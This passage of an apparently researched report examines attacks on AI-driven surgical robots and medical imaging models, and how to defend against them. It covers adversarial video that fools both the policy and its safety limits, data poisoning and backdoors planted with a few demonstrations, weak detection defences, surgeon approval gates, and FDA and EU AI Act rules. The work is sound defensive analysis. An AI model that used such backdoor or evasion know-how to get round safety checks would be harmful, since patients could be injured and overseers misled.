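| Map and telemetry are accurate | 8 mm | 8 mm | 5 mm | 3 mm short of the artery |
| Telemetry reads 2 mm too shallow | 8 mm | 8 mm | 7 mm | 1 mm short |
| Map comes from an old scan, and the artery has moved up 4 mm | 4 mm | 8 mm | 5 mm | 1 mm too deep |
| Map comes from the attacked video and places the artery 6 mm too deep | 8 mm | 14 mm | 11 mm | 3 mm too deep |

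In the first row, the attack completely fools the policy, but the artery is still safe because the program meant to restrain the policy doesn't use the video. In the last row, the same false picture fools both the policy and the program.

A map from a scan taken before the operation doesn't depend on the video, but it goes out of date as tissue moves. A wider margin would allow for this movement. With a margin of 7 mm instead of 3 mm, the instrument would stop at a depth of 1 mm and miss the artery even in the third row, but it couldn't do any work deeper than that. In some operations the surgeon has to work right next to an artery, and in a gallbladder removal the robot has to clip and cut one.

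A forbidden region also protects only what is on the map. Confining the instrument to a small permitted space would protect everything outside that space. In the debridement tests, the lighting attack moved the gripper an average of 43 mm from its normal path, and a tight boundary around the wound would probably have stopped the gripper much sooner. Neither method prevents damage inside the robot's intended work area.

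### Keeping poisoned data out

Authentication and motion limits do little to stop a developer from training on bad data. As a precaution, developers can keep a record of who made each scan or demonstration, when, and with what equipment, along with a code that reveals later changes. If a contributor turns out to be dishonest, the developers can find and remove everything that person supplied. But the record can't show that a contributor was honest. Abtahi and colleagues consider insiders with ordinary access the most realistic poisoners, and files from these insiders would have valid records.

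Developers can also review the data. If someone checks a random share s of a collection that contains k poisoned examples, and always recognises a poisoned example on sight, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Three poisoned demonstrations were enough to plant a backdoor in the small robot arm that Bühler and Schutera tested. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, a reviewer would have to watch 63% of the recordings, whatever the size of the set. That is easy for 80 recordings but laborious for 22,900. For the same chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned images in a hypothetical collection of a million, a reviewer would need to check only about 1.2%, or some 12,000 images.

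Reviewers often cannot recognise poisoned data. According to Abtahi and colleagues, routine quality checks look for labelling mistakes and technical failures, and carefully made poisoned data passes them. Finding a coordinated campaign may require comparing many patients' records. American and European privacy law permits some such analysis, but most institutions avoid doing it on a large scale for fear of breaking the rules.

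A trusted test set, collected separately, can reveal a general fault such as the shifted tumour outline. The test data should come from different hospitals, and the results should be broken down by site and by scanner. In the earlier hypothetical case, outlines moved by 4 mm only for one scanner's patients. If that scanner supplied 5% of the test cases, the average error over all patients would be 0.2 mm, but a separate average for that scanner would show the full 4 mm.

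A test set without the trigger can't reveal a backdoor, so some detection methods search for the trigger itself. For each label, they look for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any image. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. This search is much harder for a robot, because a policy has no short list of labels to try, and the trigger may be a word, an object or both together.

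In studies from the past two years, the six defences tested in *Poisoning the Pixels* gave segmentation models only limited protection, and the robot backdoor designed by Zhou and colleagues remained after further training on clean data. Such training is still worth doing because it can weaken a backdoor, but it doesn't prove that a model is safe.

Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing several models from different makers, or several versions of one model, and having doctors review cases where the outputs differ. A newly poisoned version might stand out from the older ones. The method would fail if every model had learned from the same poisoned public dataset. The researchers describe the proposal as unvalidated. Each additional model costs money to buy and run, but they have not assessed the proposal's cost.

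If doctors discover a backdoor, the developers need an older model and data they are confident are clean. Keeping both is cheap compared with repeating years of data collection.

### The surgeon as a safeguard

A surgeon can notice many failures that software misses and can take over when the robot stops. But the surgeon is a poor defence against a sudden movement, because an instrument can travel several millimetres before anyone reacts. The surgeon may also be looking at the same false image the robot is using, or may mistake a false caption for an ordinary equipment readout.

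Surgeons can guard against attacks better if the robot has to wait for their approval. It could stop before each clip or cut, show where it will act, and continue only after the surgeon agrees. The gallbladder procedure by Kim and colleagues has 17 tasks, so a five-second pause before each would add 85 seconds. The video should reach the surgeon's console by a separate path, because otherwise the surgeon may approve an action based on images the attacker has altered.

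Approval before a step doesn't protect the patient during the step, so it works best together with a forbidden region. The surgeon marks the structures to avoid, and the program enforces those limits faster than a person could. But the surgeon has to update the marks as the tissue moves, which uses up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the main legal duty comes from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. To get permission to sell one, a company must have a plan for dealing with weaknesses found after sale, a process for supplying updates, and a list of the device's software components. The requirements are meant to "demonstrate reasonable assurance that the device and related systems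 are cybersecure", according to the statute as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The current version of the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, dated 3 February 2026, recommends authentication, cryptography and checks on the integrity of code and data, among other controls. It is guidance, so manufacturers may use other methods that meet the law. The FDA also wants manufacturers to describe how their devices would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once, and to have testers try to break in. Test reports should state who the testers were and how independent they were of the designers. After release, the FDA recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals, such as once a year.

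Those measures are well suited to attacks on video links and commands, but less so to adversarial examples. One of the recommended methods, fuzz testing, feeds a program large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it fails. An adversarial image is a valid file, and random changes to an image almost never make it adversarial, so a model could pass a thorough fuzz test and still be fooled by PGD every time.

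The FDA's separate guidance on the AI itself, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft, not for implementation, in July 2026. It asks manufacturers to explain how they collected, labelled, stored and controlled their data. It also says FDA reviewers need to know whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example because they come from completely different clinical sites, and whether the developers had access to the test data. The draft recommends reporting performance by site and by type of equipment. The FDA cites bias as its concern, but the breakdown could also expose poisoned data from one hospital or scanner.

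The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets manufacturers have certain future changes to an AI model approved in advance. A company could use such a plan to retrain a model after finding a weakness. Each retraining also gives attackers a new chance to poison the data, so the plan needs to include the same checks for new data as for the original data.

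European law is more explicit about these attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. It names data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples, and requires makers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to them. The article doesn't set a perturbation budget a system must withstand or a success rate it must maintain under attack.

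High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, which would cover a surgical robot controlled by a learned policy. The requirements for AI in such products were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 August 2028. The medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to protect software against unauthorised access, but it does not mention adversarial examples or poisoned data.
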